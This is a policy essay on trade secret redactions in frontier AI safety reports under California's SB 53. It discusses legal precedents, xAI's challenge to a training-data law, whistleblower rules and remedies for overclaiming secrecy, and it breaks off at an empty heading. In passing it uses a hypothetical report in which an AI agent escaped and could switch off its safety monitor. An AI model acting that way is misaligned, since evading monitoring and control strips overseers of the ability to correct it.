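Frontier developers now test their models under SB 53, a California statute that lets them redact trade secrets. If California repealed that permission in 2028 and ordered developers to publish the results they had redacted in 2026, they would compare their position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. They couldn't claim to have lost the results, because SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years.

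The comparison isn't exact, because Monsanto gave its data to the agency under a guarantee of confidentiality, whereas a developer that redacts a passage keeps it to itself. The developer's claim would be stronger for information it had sent to the state. The California Legislature barred trade secrets from the state's yearly reports on incidents and from similar reports that the attorney general must produce on employees' warnings. The act doesn't require a developer to describe the engineering fix from line 8 in an incident report, but a developer that did so could say it had relied on this rule. It couldn't claim to have expected complete secrecy, because the act lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature and the governor.

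Most of these problems disappear if a new law covers only future findings. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that companies have a stronger takings claim against a retroactive law than against a law they knew about in advance. He describes SB 53's redactions as a safety valve that reduces the risk of such claims. The redactions do reduce that risk today, but they could also make the act harder to strengthen later, because the longer developers rely on them, the more easily they can argue that they expected secrecy, as Hattingh worried.

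### Cigarettes, raisins and drug prices

Unlike Monsanto, a frontier developer gets no permission to sell in exchange for its data, so its lawyer would prefer to talk about cigarettes.

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give health officials a list of each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity. Officials could publish the lists if they found that publication could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a divided First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for the companies. Judge Torruella's lead opinion considered how much the companies would lose, what they had reasonably expected, and the nature of the government's action. He found that publication would destroy the lists' value as secrets, and that the state hadn't shown it needed to publish complete lists to protect smokers. He also rejected the argument that the companies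 had agreed to give up their secrets by choosing to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts.

*Reilly* is a good precedent for a developer that wants to protect its training recipe, but a weaker one for line 1, because a rival can learn how to make a product from a list of ingredients but usually not from a finding of danger. The Massachusetts statute also required companies to report nicotine yields, but the property dispute was about the ingredient lists.

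The U.S. Supreme Court revisited *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The government argued that growers had accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed because selling produce is not a special benefit that the government grants. It distinguished the earlier case: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A state could argue that a model that helps novices toward a biological weapon is more like the pesticide. That seems right as common sense, but *Horne* doesn't settle whether a state can demand secrets about a dangerous product that it doesn't license.

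Oregon's drug-pricing law has a mechanism that would suit AI better than all-or-nothing publication. Manufacturers must explain certain prices and price increases to a state agency, which publishes the information but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling for PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, and rejected its claims under the takings clause and the First Amendment. PhRMA had challenged the law as a whole, so a manufacturer might still win compensation for the disclosure of one particularly valuable secret.

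This may not be the last ruling on Oregon's law. An application to stay the ruling was pending in July 2026, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed in a different case, about AI training data.

A developer that wins a takings case today might get money rather than an order keeping its finding secret. In *Reilly*, the judges blocked Massachusetts from enforcing its ingredient rule. But in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that courts have no reason to block a taking if the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation. On that reasoning, California might have to pay for a trade secret but could still publish it.

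### xAI's lawsuit

The AI training-data case, *X.AI v. Bonta*, concerns AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

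xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025. It claimed that its datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. A day later it posted a short summary that, in its view, revealed no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case went on. Its motion said the law would hand competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

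Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But to win on the takings claim, xAI first had to show that the law would make it disclose trade secrets, and its complaint described the industry more than xAI itself. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, xAI conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap but argued that the differences matter to competition. xAI didn't allege that its own datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

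Judge Bernal agreed that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he found the company's "generalized, abstract pleading" prevented a ruling in its favour at that stage. He thus required the company to identify its trade secrets specifically, as is usual in trade secret cases, even though its claim was constitutional.

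OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing, which Sokhansanj thinks could hurt xAI's case. If the attorney general accepts those summaries as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show that the law requires it to reveal more than its competitors.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. A law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak, and courts use three tests for such laws, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out:

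- Strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what a speaker must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising. It also applies to commercial speech and is the easiest for the state to pass. The required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to a substantial interest, and the duty must not be unjustified or too burdensome.

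Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models before choosing one. He seemed inclined to regard them as factual and uncontroversial, but he used intermediate scrutiny because the U.S. Supreme Court had applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He rejected xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary. xAI therefore had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, which was not enough for an injunction.

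The company also argued that the law was too vague, partly because it doesn't define "dataset". Bernal was unconvinced, since xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the arguments. In its written reply, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California's lawyers answered that the company still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

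The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and its allies support California in the appeal and call the summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The comparison is sensible on free speech, since courts often uphold product labeling requirements, but risky on the takings claim, since Massachusetts lost *Reilly* over ingredient lists. California's best response is that a manufacturer can't copy a cigarette from a label that names only general kinds of ingredients, and that AB 2013 requires little more than that.

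### From training data to danger

A developer that challenged a law requiring it to publish line 2 would likewise have to explain what rivals could do with the 71% figure. A general claim that evaluation results are commercially sensitive would do little to help its case. If explaining the details in public would reveal the secret, the developer could file them under seal.

The takings claim is weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013 because SB 53 has a redaction rule for trade secrets and AB 2013 does not. A developer that redacts a genuine trade secret has no loss to be compensated for. A free speech claim is a more serious threat because a developer can bring one even if the finding is not a trade secret. Redaction also wouldn't satisfy a developer that objected to publishing line 1 at all.

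Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts. Supporters of California's law consider such a ruling unlikely but very damaging. A ruling based on takings or vagueness would probably do these laws less harm. Even if the state wins, intermediate scrutiny would give companies better grounds to sue than the *Zauderer* standard would. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, explains that it has asked the court to apply a relaxed standard to laws that require disclosure of accurate information about commercial products.

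A court could use a different test for disclosures about dangerous abilities than for disclosures about training data. A developer can report where it got its data without expressing an opinion, but Line 4 is almost entirely opinion, because the developer has to judge how likely a harm is and how well its safeguards work. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements where they can, citing a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked it because the reports required businesses "to opine on" those risks. However, that law was partly about harmful content, which raised fears of censorship that a report on biological weapons wouldn't.

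The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in a ruling on California's climate disclosure rules. It allowed the state to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The parallel is imperfect because the court also blocked required reports of indirect emissions, which are quantities, not opinions about risk.

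A danger finding may also be controversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from cell phones kept in a pocket, but struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts may disagree just as much about whether a model gives novices "substantial" help. California would answer that SB 53 lets developers write their own thresholds. A developer publishing line 1 would be reporting that its model crossed a threshold the company set, so the state wouldn't be making it endorse an official view of the danger.

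Bernal also relied on customers' interest in comparing products. People choosing a chatbot might want to know about line 1, but the finding matters more to everyone who could die in an attack, most of whom aren't customers. A court could still treat it as information about a product on sale. That would be much harder for line 4, which concerns a model that the company uses only internally and doesn't sell. The summary of line 4 goes only to the state, and Bernal distinguished reports to the government from direct public disclosure. If California made these assessments public, it could no longer rely on that distinction, and its argument about customers is weakest for models that aren't sold.

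The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they cleaned their data and why. A high-level answer might confirm that a filter exists without showing whether it works, and so avoid giving rivals the sort of negative information that could qualify as a trade secret.

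### When an individual discloses

An employee who has read the reasons behind line 4 may think that "moderate" is far too optimistic. The company may have broken no law, since it made its assessment honestly and sent the state a summary on time. Whether the employee can safely tell someone depends on which rule applies:

| Rule | Who has protection | Who may hear the secret | Does a lawful but dangerous practice count? |
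|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, section 40, comment c | Potentially anyone | No fixed list | Yes, if the information is relevant to public health or safety |
| Federal immunity, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | Any individual | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | Not for reports to officials or lawyers, which must concern a suspected violation of law |
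| EU directive, Article 5 | Anyone the owner sues | No fixed list; may include the press | Possibly, as "misconduct" or "wrongdoing" |
| SB 53's employee protections | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in the same group who has authority to investigate or correct the problem | Yes, if it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |

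The Restatement is the most generously worded of these sources, but it has the least legal force. Its comment says a court is "likely" to recognize a privilege for disclosing information relevant to public health or safety, or to a crime or tort. The court would consider what the information was, why the person disclosed it, and how they got it. This would suit an employee who came across line 1 at work and gave it to a newspaper as a warning. But the Restatement isn't a statute, and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act has no such privilege. Varadarajan (2014), in *Trade Secret Fair Use*, found only one case that used the comment's language, and that court refused the privilege. The defendant was a company that had allegedly used a drug manufacturer's secrets in patent litigation, not a whistleblower.

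Federal immunity is more dependable. Under section 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, an individual isn't liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets an individual includes in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal statute from a person who never received it.

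The immunity covers reports of a suspected violation, and the employee worried about line 4 may not have one to report. A developer that tells the state the risk is moderate while believing it is severe may have made a materially false statement, which SB 53 forbids. But if the developer honestly reached the wrong conclusion, the employee may have only a disagreement to report, and the immunity might not apply.

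Under California's SB 53, a developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against one who does. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Once the employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for independent, legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to protect the employee while the case continues must also consider whether the developer's conduct would deter colleagues from reporting.

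SB 53 doesn't expressly give the employee immunity from a trade secret lawsuit. If the developer sued, the employee could argue that the suit was retaliation, and that the disclosure wasn't improper because the act prevents the developer from enforcing a promise not to talk to the attorney general. These are good arguments, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer the explicit federal immunity, so they would look for a plausible violation to mention in the report.

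The larger weakness is the definition of a covered employee. It requires responsibility for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes an engineer who works on training and notices that the schedule in line 5 leaves no time for safety tests. Outside evaluators don't appear to qualify either, since the definition refers to employees. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation rather than a lawful danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and send monthly updates on any investigation. Officers and directors receive these reports at least every three months, except that an officer or director doesn't receive a report that accuses them.

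Article 5 of the EU directive could protect the training engineer too. A court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to exercise freedom of expression, or to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in order to protect the general public interest. The article also protects workers who tell their representatives, if the representatives need the information to do their job. Because the article lists wrongdoing separately from illegal activity, the engineer could argue that a lawful but reckless schedule counts as wrongdoing. A developer that had weighed the danger carefully and reported it to the AI Office could reasonably dispute this. The directive's recitals also allow courts to excuse a person who had every reason to believe in good faith that their conduct met the directive's conditions.

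None of the American statutory protections covers an employee who goes straight to the press. Varadarajan explains that courts have been more lenient toward recipients of a secret than toward the employees who leak it, especially if the recipients are established news organizations. In 1994, a meatpacking company failed to stop CBS from broadcasting footage of unsanitary practices in its factory. In 1999, Ford failed to get a preliminary injunction against a website operator who published its plans on fuel economy and emissions.

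Such orders are hard to get because judges generally may not suppress speech before deciding whether the law protects it. But in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's highest court held that an injunction against posting technical secrets about DVD copy protection could be constitutional, partly because the secrets weren't a matter of public concern. A warning about biological weapons would be one. The test questions in line 3 would be a harder case, since the public needs to know about the danger but not how to recreate it.

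### Hazards that courts may not hide

If the victim in line 6 sued, the developer might also try to keep the finding secret by asking the judge to seal the evidence, or by paying the victim to settle and keep quiet.

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, section 69.081 of the Florida Statutes, bars courts from issuing orders that have the purpose or effect of concealing a "public hazard", or information that could help people protect themselves from injury by one. It also voids any part of a contract that conceals a public hazard. The act protects trade secrets only if they are "not pertinent to public hazards". Anyone the secrecy substantially affects, including news organizations, can challenge it. If a party shows good cause for secrecy, the judge examines the disputed material in private before deciding.

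This is a rare American statute under which a product's danger directly overrides trade secret protection. Even a valuable secret loses protection if it concerns a public hazard, so a judge wouldn't need to decide whether line 1 had competitive value.

But the statute defines a public hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". A dangerous car part meets that definition if it has hurt somebody and is still on the road. A model that could help with a biological weapon but hasn't yet done so doesn't meet it, no matter how many people it might kill. Line 6 is a closer case because an intrusion has happened and could happen again. A judge would have to decide whether damage to a company's computers is an "injury".

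A state that wanted a similar rule for frontier AI would therefore have to cover hazards that haven't hurt anyone yet. It could do this by barring judges from sealing the fact that a model had crossed its developer's own danger threshold. Florida's statute also doesn't require companies to publish what they know, so it wouldn't help the public until somebody sued or signed an agreement.

### A fair-use defence

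Varadarajan would give judges more flexibility by adding a defence to trade secret law similar to fair use in copyright. Fair use excuses some unauthorized uses of a work, such as quoting a novel in a hostile review. She proposes a similar defence for trade secrets because the existing ones mostly depend on how a person got the information and ignore the good that disclosing it might do. The reverse engineering defence, for example, protects someone who takes a product apart, but not an employee who learned the same fact at work.

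A court would consider the purpose of the disclosure, the kind of information, how much of the secret the defendant used and whether they improved on it, and the effect on the owner's market and incentives to innovate. The defendant would have to prove that the disclosure was fair. The judge would then decide separately whether the defendant should pay the owner a reasonable royalty. A rival that turned a secret into a much better product would usually have to pay a royalty, but someone who disclosed it to educate the public about health or safety usually wouldn't.

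This test would favor an employee who published line 1 as a warning. The purpose isn't commercial, and Varadarajan wouldn't count sales that the owner lost because the public learned of a health risk, just as a bad review can be fair even if it reduces a novel's sales. Her test excludes much the same losses as footnote 15. The effect on incentives also seems limited, because large developers have to assess catastrophic risk whether or not the results stay secret. The prospect of publication might, however, make them assess it less thoroughly.

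An employee who published the training schedule in line 5 would have a weaker defence. Varadarajan would protect business information, such as prices, less than technical information, because companies have enough reason to create business information anyway. That would help the employee slightly if the judge treated the schedule as a business plan. But unless the schedule showed that the developer was skipping safety work, publishing it would mainly help rivals.

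She prefers a general defence to a list of exemptions because legislators can't foresee every useful disclosure and industries lobby against limits on their rights. Courts could create it themselves, as they did for copyright more than a century before Congress put fair use into a statute. That route has become harder since she wrote, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 specifies which disclosures to excuse, and a judge could reasonably infer that Congress didn't want courts to excuse many more.

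The usual objection to fair use is that nobody knows in advance what is fair. This is a serious problem for an employee, who needs to know before calling a reporter. Varadarajan expects typical cases to become clearer over time. She also thinks the uncertainty might help if it encouraged inventors to rely on patents, which make inventions public. But nobody can patent the fact that a model is dangerous, so this wouldn't make findings like line 1 public.

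Her four factors also don't address a disclosure that is dangerous in itself. An employee might publish the weapon-related questions in line 3 for a public-spirited reason, to prove that the company's test was poor. Because her list isn't exhaustive, a judge could add the risk to the public as another factor. An employee who published the 71% and a general criticism of the test would then have a much better defence than one who published the questions.

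## Why companies claim too much, and what checks them

Under SB 53, no official has to approve a redaction before the developer publishes its report. A developer can black out line 1 of the sample report, call it a trade secret, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Until someone does, the line stays hidden even if the claim is weak. Hattingh expects companies to withhold information that is only arguably a trade secret, since courts usually settle the question only when someone disputes the claim.

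### Why a weak claim pays

Claiming a trade secret takes very little effort. The developer removes a sentence and writes a short note describing and justifying the redaction. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, and the note can leave out anything that would give the secret away. Kilic's paper on trade secrets and AI, *Into Uncharted Waters* (2024), argues more generally that such claims have become easier to make and harder to dispute.

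Redactions are hard to dispute partly because only the developer knows what it removed. A reader can't tell whether a redaction hides a danger finding or a detail of the training schedule. The California Legislature's earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have given the state's attorney general access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol. The governor vetoed it and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text but not to send it to anyone. To see it, the attorney general would need a reason to open an investigation and would then have to demand the text.

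Few others can challenge a company's redactions. Someone who is refused a federal record under the Freedom of Information Act can appeal within the agency and then sue, and the agency has to prove that its refusal was lawful. A reader of a redacted SB 53 report has no similar right. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the act has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even a suspicious attorney general might hesitate over the expense of litigating a single redacted sentence. Buccafusco and colleagues cite a 2013 survey that put the average cost of trade secret litigation at between $425,000 and $2.95 million.

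Officials who hold the information risk more by releasing it than by withholding it. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses a trade secret can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and fired, and the company may also sue the agency. An employee who wrongly accepts a company's claim will probably face no complaint, because the people who needed the information don't know what they missed. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for a company that redacts too much is a civil penalty of $1 million.

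Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, argues that federal officials are more cautious than the law requires. He says Congress has given most major regulators, though not the Federal Trade Commission, statutory power to disclose at least some genuine trade secrets. Yet in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, wrote that federal laws generally prohibit such disclosures. If Morten is right, companies benefit because officials think the law forbids more disclosure than it does.

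### A calculation

The figures in this example are invented, except for the $1 million maximum penalty. Suppose hiding line 1 would save the developer $5 million in sales, and preparing the redaction costs $20,000. The developer's lawyers think the claim would have a 90% chance of failing if anyone reviewed it. If it fails, the developer has to publish the line, loses the $5 million and pays a $1 million penalty.

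If the state reviews 2% of redactions, the chance that this one fails is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. The developer's expected gain from the weak claim is:

$5,000,000 − $20,000 − 0.018 × ($5,000,000 + $1,000,000) = $4,872,000

The penalty reduces the expected gain by only $18,000. To make the claim unprofitable, the state would need a much larger penalty or many more reviews:

| Share of redactions reviewed | Penalty at which the weak claim stops paying |
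|---|---|
| 2% | About $272 million |
| 20% | About $23 million |
| 50% | About $6.1 million |
| 100% | About $0.5 million |

Only the last of these penalties is within SB 53's limit. Occasional reviews would still discourage trivial claims. If a redaction were worth only $50,000 to the developer, the $1 million penalty would make a weak claim unprofitable once the state reviewed about 3% of redactions. But that review rate would do almost nothing to stop a company from hiding its worst findings.

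Large penalties can also discourage honest claims. Suppose a different passage contains a real secret worth $400,000, and the developer's lawyers think a reviewer would have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim. With a 20% review rate and a $23 million penalty, the developer would expect to lose about $88,000 by claiming it. It might therefore publish a secret that the law allows it to keep.

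The table assumes that a failed claim costs the developer the whole $5 million. But if the review comes a year late and the developer has already earned half of it, the developer keeps $2.5 million whatever the reviewer decides. Even with a review of every redaction, the penalty would then have to be about $3 million.

Real developers can't calculate these probabilities so precisely, and some would refuse to make a claim they thought was weak. But the example shows why a fee for claiming secrecy wouldn't solve the problem. Buccafusco and colleagues point out that a harmful secret may be worth more to a company than a harmless one. As the fee rose, it would deter claims to useful secrets of ordinary value before it stopped the company from hiding a danger.

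### Chemicals and fracking

The chemical industry has claimed secrecy for decades, and its record is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Striking a Balance* (Rowe, 2011) repeats a 2010 *Washington Post* figure that 95% of the notices companies sent to the US government about new chemicals requested some secrecy. Critics said this secrecy made dangers hard to control and kept consumers from knowing which toxic substances they might encounter.

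The 95% is the share of notices that contained at least one secrecy request. It doesn't measure how much of each notice the companies wanted to hide or how many requests were unjustified. If every notice had 50 items and each item had an independent 6% chance of being claimed as secret, about 95% of notices would still contain a claim. Companies also file these notices before selling the chemical, when rivals may know nothing about it and secrecy is most valuable. The figure shows that asking for secrecy was routine. To measure overclaiming, somebody would have to make companies justify a random sample of claims and count how many failed.

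Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, provides clearer examples of companies claiming too much. Drillers inject chemical fluids into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. Buccafusco and colleagues describe companies that refused even to name the chemicals, arguing that competitors could use the names to reverse engineer their processes. Some refused to tell medical staff who were treating people hurt in fracking accidents. That refusal went well beyond what protection from competitors required, because medical staff don't compete with drillers and could have promised to keep the names confidential.

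A dispute in Wyoming shows how long it can take to test such a claim. The Powder River Basin Resource Council, a conservation group, took the state's oil and gas commission to court to learn which chemicals companies were using. *Private Data, Public Safety* (Fan, 2015) notes that in 2014 Wyoming's highest court sent the case back for further consideration without deciding whether the chemicals' names were trade secrets. After a delay of that length, an AI developer would probably have stopped selling the model that the finding was about.

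These are individual disputes, so they don't show how common overclaiming is in fracking. Ingredients can help a rival make the product, so drillers have a stronger case for hiding them than AI developers have for hiding line 1. But AI developers have the same incentive to try to hide it.

### Reasons to publish

There is very little direct evidence about redactions in AI safety reports. Nobody seems to have published a count of them or tested how many would survive a legal challenge. Hattingh's warning is an argument from incentives, and he made it before California's governor signed SB 53. METR found that most of the redactions it reviewed in Anthropic's reports were justified, but a company that invites an outside evaluator to read the full text may be unusually careful. xAI failed to identify a specific secret when it challenged California's training-data law, but that dispute wasn't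 about a finding that a model was dangerous. Buccafusco and colleagues note that there is little empirical research on trade secrets in general, partly because information that companies hide is hard to study.

Developers also have reasons to publish. They want customers, governments and potential employees to trust them, and a visible redaction in a safety report can cause more suspicion than a mildly embarrassing result. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) cites Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that the companies covered by SB 53 were basically already doing what it requires. The article also reports that they were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under the act. According to Constantin, OpenAI opposed SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it. A company that planned to hide as much as possible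 would be unlikely to make that request.

But this pressure is weakest when a company has the most reason to hide a finding. OpenAI made its request after the public knew about the Hugging Face breach. A company gains trust by publishing a reassuring score but may lose it by publishing an alarming one. Competition doesn't reliably force companies to disclose either, since Tesla kept redacting its driver-assistance crash narratives while other carmakers published theirs.

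A more serious objection to strict review is that it could make developers less honest with themselves. Suppose the person writing line 4 knows that a state official will read every word and may order the company to publish it. That person might write "monitoring has some limitations" instead of explaining that an agent could switch the monitor off. The public would then see an unredacted but less informative report, and the company's own managers might not learn about the problem.

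Buccafusco and colleagues describe a more extreme version of this problem, in which a company that can't keep information secret stops collecting it. Their example is Google deciding not to gather detailed figures on the makeup of its workforce. They also acknowledge that companies would create some information anyway, because regulators require it or because it helps improve their products. That applies to much of the sample report, since a developer needs to know why its agent escaped to prevent another escape.

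The danger is greater for frank opinions and for optional work, such as an extra test that might produce an alarming score. This concern is plausible, and it's a reason for officials to be careful about how much of an assessment they publish. It isn't a strong reason to let the developer decide alone, because a confidential reviewer can read a blunt description of a weakness without publishing it.

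### What each remedy would catch

A redaction can be wrong in several ways. The information may never have been a trade secret, or it may have stopped being one. It may also be a real secret that the public needs to know. The possible remedies catch different mistakes:

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of each redaction, with the original kept for five years | Claims that make no sense even as described | Weak claims with plausible labels | Very little |
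| Proof when the developer files the report | Claims with no specific competitive use | Invented uses that nobody checks | Lawyers' and engineers' time |
| An expiry date | Secrets that have lost their value | Weak claims before they expire | Renewing the claims that remain valid |
| An independent reviewer who sees the full text | Weak claims, and findings removed along with a method | Facts the developer left out of the full text | Expert staff and the risk of leaks |
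| Penalties | Deliberate overclaiming that somebody detects | Claims that nobody reviews | Some honest claims |
| Controlled access for researchers | Mistakes and dangers that officials overlooked | Information the state doesn't hold | Screening users and enforcing their promises |
| A balancing test in court | Real secrets that matter more to the public than to the company | Claims that nobody takes to court | Delay and unpredictable results |

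SB 53 already contains the first remedy, which requires developers to keep the unredacted original for five years. This is useful because the developer can't change its account of what it removed once an investigation begins. But an attorney general who obtains the text of line 1 in the fourth year may be able to punish the company, though it will be too late to warn most of the model's users.

Requiring proof at filing would make the developer justify secrecy before benefiting from it. Rowe describes EPA rules that required a company to explain how disclosure would cause substantial harm to its competitive position. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would have to explain why it redacted line 2 when it filed, not only if a dispute reached court. Some developers would still submit impressive but unfounded explanations, so the requirement would be much more useful if someone reviewed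 them.

Hattingh proposes that the developer send its redactions, with its reasons, to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer would get a hearing and could suggest another way to inform the public, such as a range instead of an exact score. It would then publish a corrected version. Hattingh points out that federal law on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already let officials challenge secrecy claims, and that members of the public can petition for a challenge under the chemicals law.

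An expiry date on trade secret claims would help even if officials were too busy to review any of them, because the developer would have to act to keep the information secret. If a claim covering evaluation scores lapsed after six months, the developer would renew it only for scores that still mattered. Officials could then concentrate on the renewals. But an expiry date would not stop a developer from hiding a danger finding for the first six months.

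### Who would read the full text

Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that governments have the resources to review secrets properly. The US patent office has more than 8,000 examiners for its 500,000 to 600,000 applications a year. The Federal Trade Commission has five attorneys and five information specialists for more than 1,500 public-records requests. Those requests can also be harder to judge than a patent application. For example, a team of experts might need months to find out whether a secret algorithm is biased.

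This objection is weaker for frontier AI because there are so few developers. As an invented example, suppose ten companies each published eight reports a year with five trade secret redactions per report, or 400 redactions in total. The Food and Drug Administration spent an average of $2,653 on each public-records request between 2008 and 2017. Even at ten times that amount per redaction, reviewing all 400 would cost about $10.6 million a year. A state could plausibly check every redaction, as the earlier calculation suggests it would need to if it wanted to keep penalties modest.

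That person may be hard to find. Hattingh doubts that an auditor chosen by the developer and hired mainly to check its safety procedures would have the interest or expertise to judge doubtful trade secret claims. Someone with the right expertise may have worked for one of the companies or may hope to. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, and a reviewer of redactions would come from the same small pool of experts.

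Penalties would work best alongside such a review. The state could order publication whenever a claim fails but fine the developer only if the claim had no reasonable basis, so that the fines don't discourage honest claims. A developer that redacted line 1 as a "training detail" would deserve a fine, but one that redacted the four-step list of scores probably wouldn't, even if its claim failed.

Buccafusco and colleagues also consider requiring anyone who requests disclosure, such as a watchdog group, to post a bond and forfeit it to the company if the information turns out to be harmless. This would discourage competitors from making nuisance requests, but a nonprofit could hardly afford a bond large enough to compensate a frontier developer for a lost secret. The rule would also punish a group for reasonably suspecting a danger that didn't exist. Buccafusco and colleagues find criminal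 penalties for requesters even less acceptable, because the fear of prison would discourage useful journalism.

### Rowe's balancing test

Rowe's proposal addresses an earlier stage, when a company refuses to give the government a secret. Her example is Toyota, which recalled more than eight million vehicles in 2010 because of faulty acceleration. She imagines that regulators ask for data from the cars' event recorders, which no law specifically requires Toyota to provide, and that Toyota refuses.

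This could easily happen under SB 53. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of line 4, and the office wants the detailed reasons. Under Rowe's "shield-or-disclose" test, the dispute would go through four steps:

1. The developer shows that the reasons contain a trade secret and explains the competitive harm that disclosure would cause. If it can't show a trade secret, the office will probably win.
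2. The office shows that the secret itself is relevant and that it needs it. A court would ask whether the information is available elsewhere, whether something else would do, and whether people could be hurt without it.
3. The court weighs the need against the possible injury to the developer.
4. If the office wins, the court decides how much the developer must hand over and on what terms. It could order the office to keep the information sealed.

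Suppose line 4 rests on a claim that staff would notice an escaped agent within a day. The office may need the alert system's test results to judge that claim, but it probably doesn't need the source code. A court could order the developer to provide the results but let it withhold the code. The test separates the two well because it depends on the need for each secret, not just on the general importance of safety.

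The first step of Rowe's test would also stop some overclaiming. It requires the harm to come from competitors, so the developer couldn't rely on the fear that customers would leave. But someone still has to start the case, and a court may take months to decide it. Rowe also designed the test for disclosure to the government. To use it for publication, a court would have to give more weight to the developer's possible loss, because publication destroys the secret.

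Hattingh would let the public's need override a trade secret in published reports too. His proposed clause would forbid a trade secret redaction if the information is necessary to reasonably inform the public about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It would catch mistaken redactions that the other checks mostly can't, because the developer's trade secret claim may be valid. But the developer would first decide what to redact, so the attorney general would need to review those decisions.

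### Controlled access

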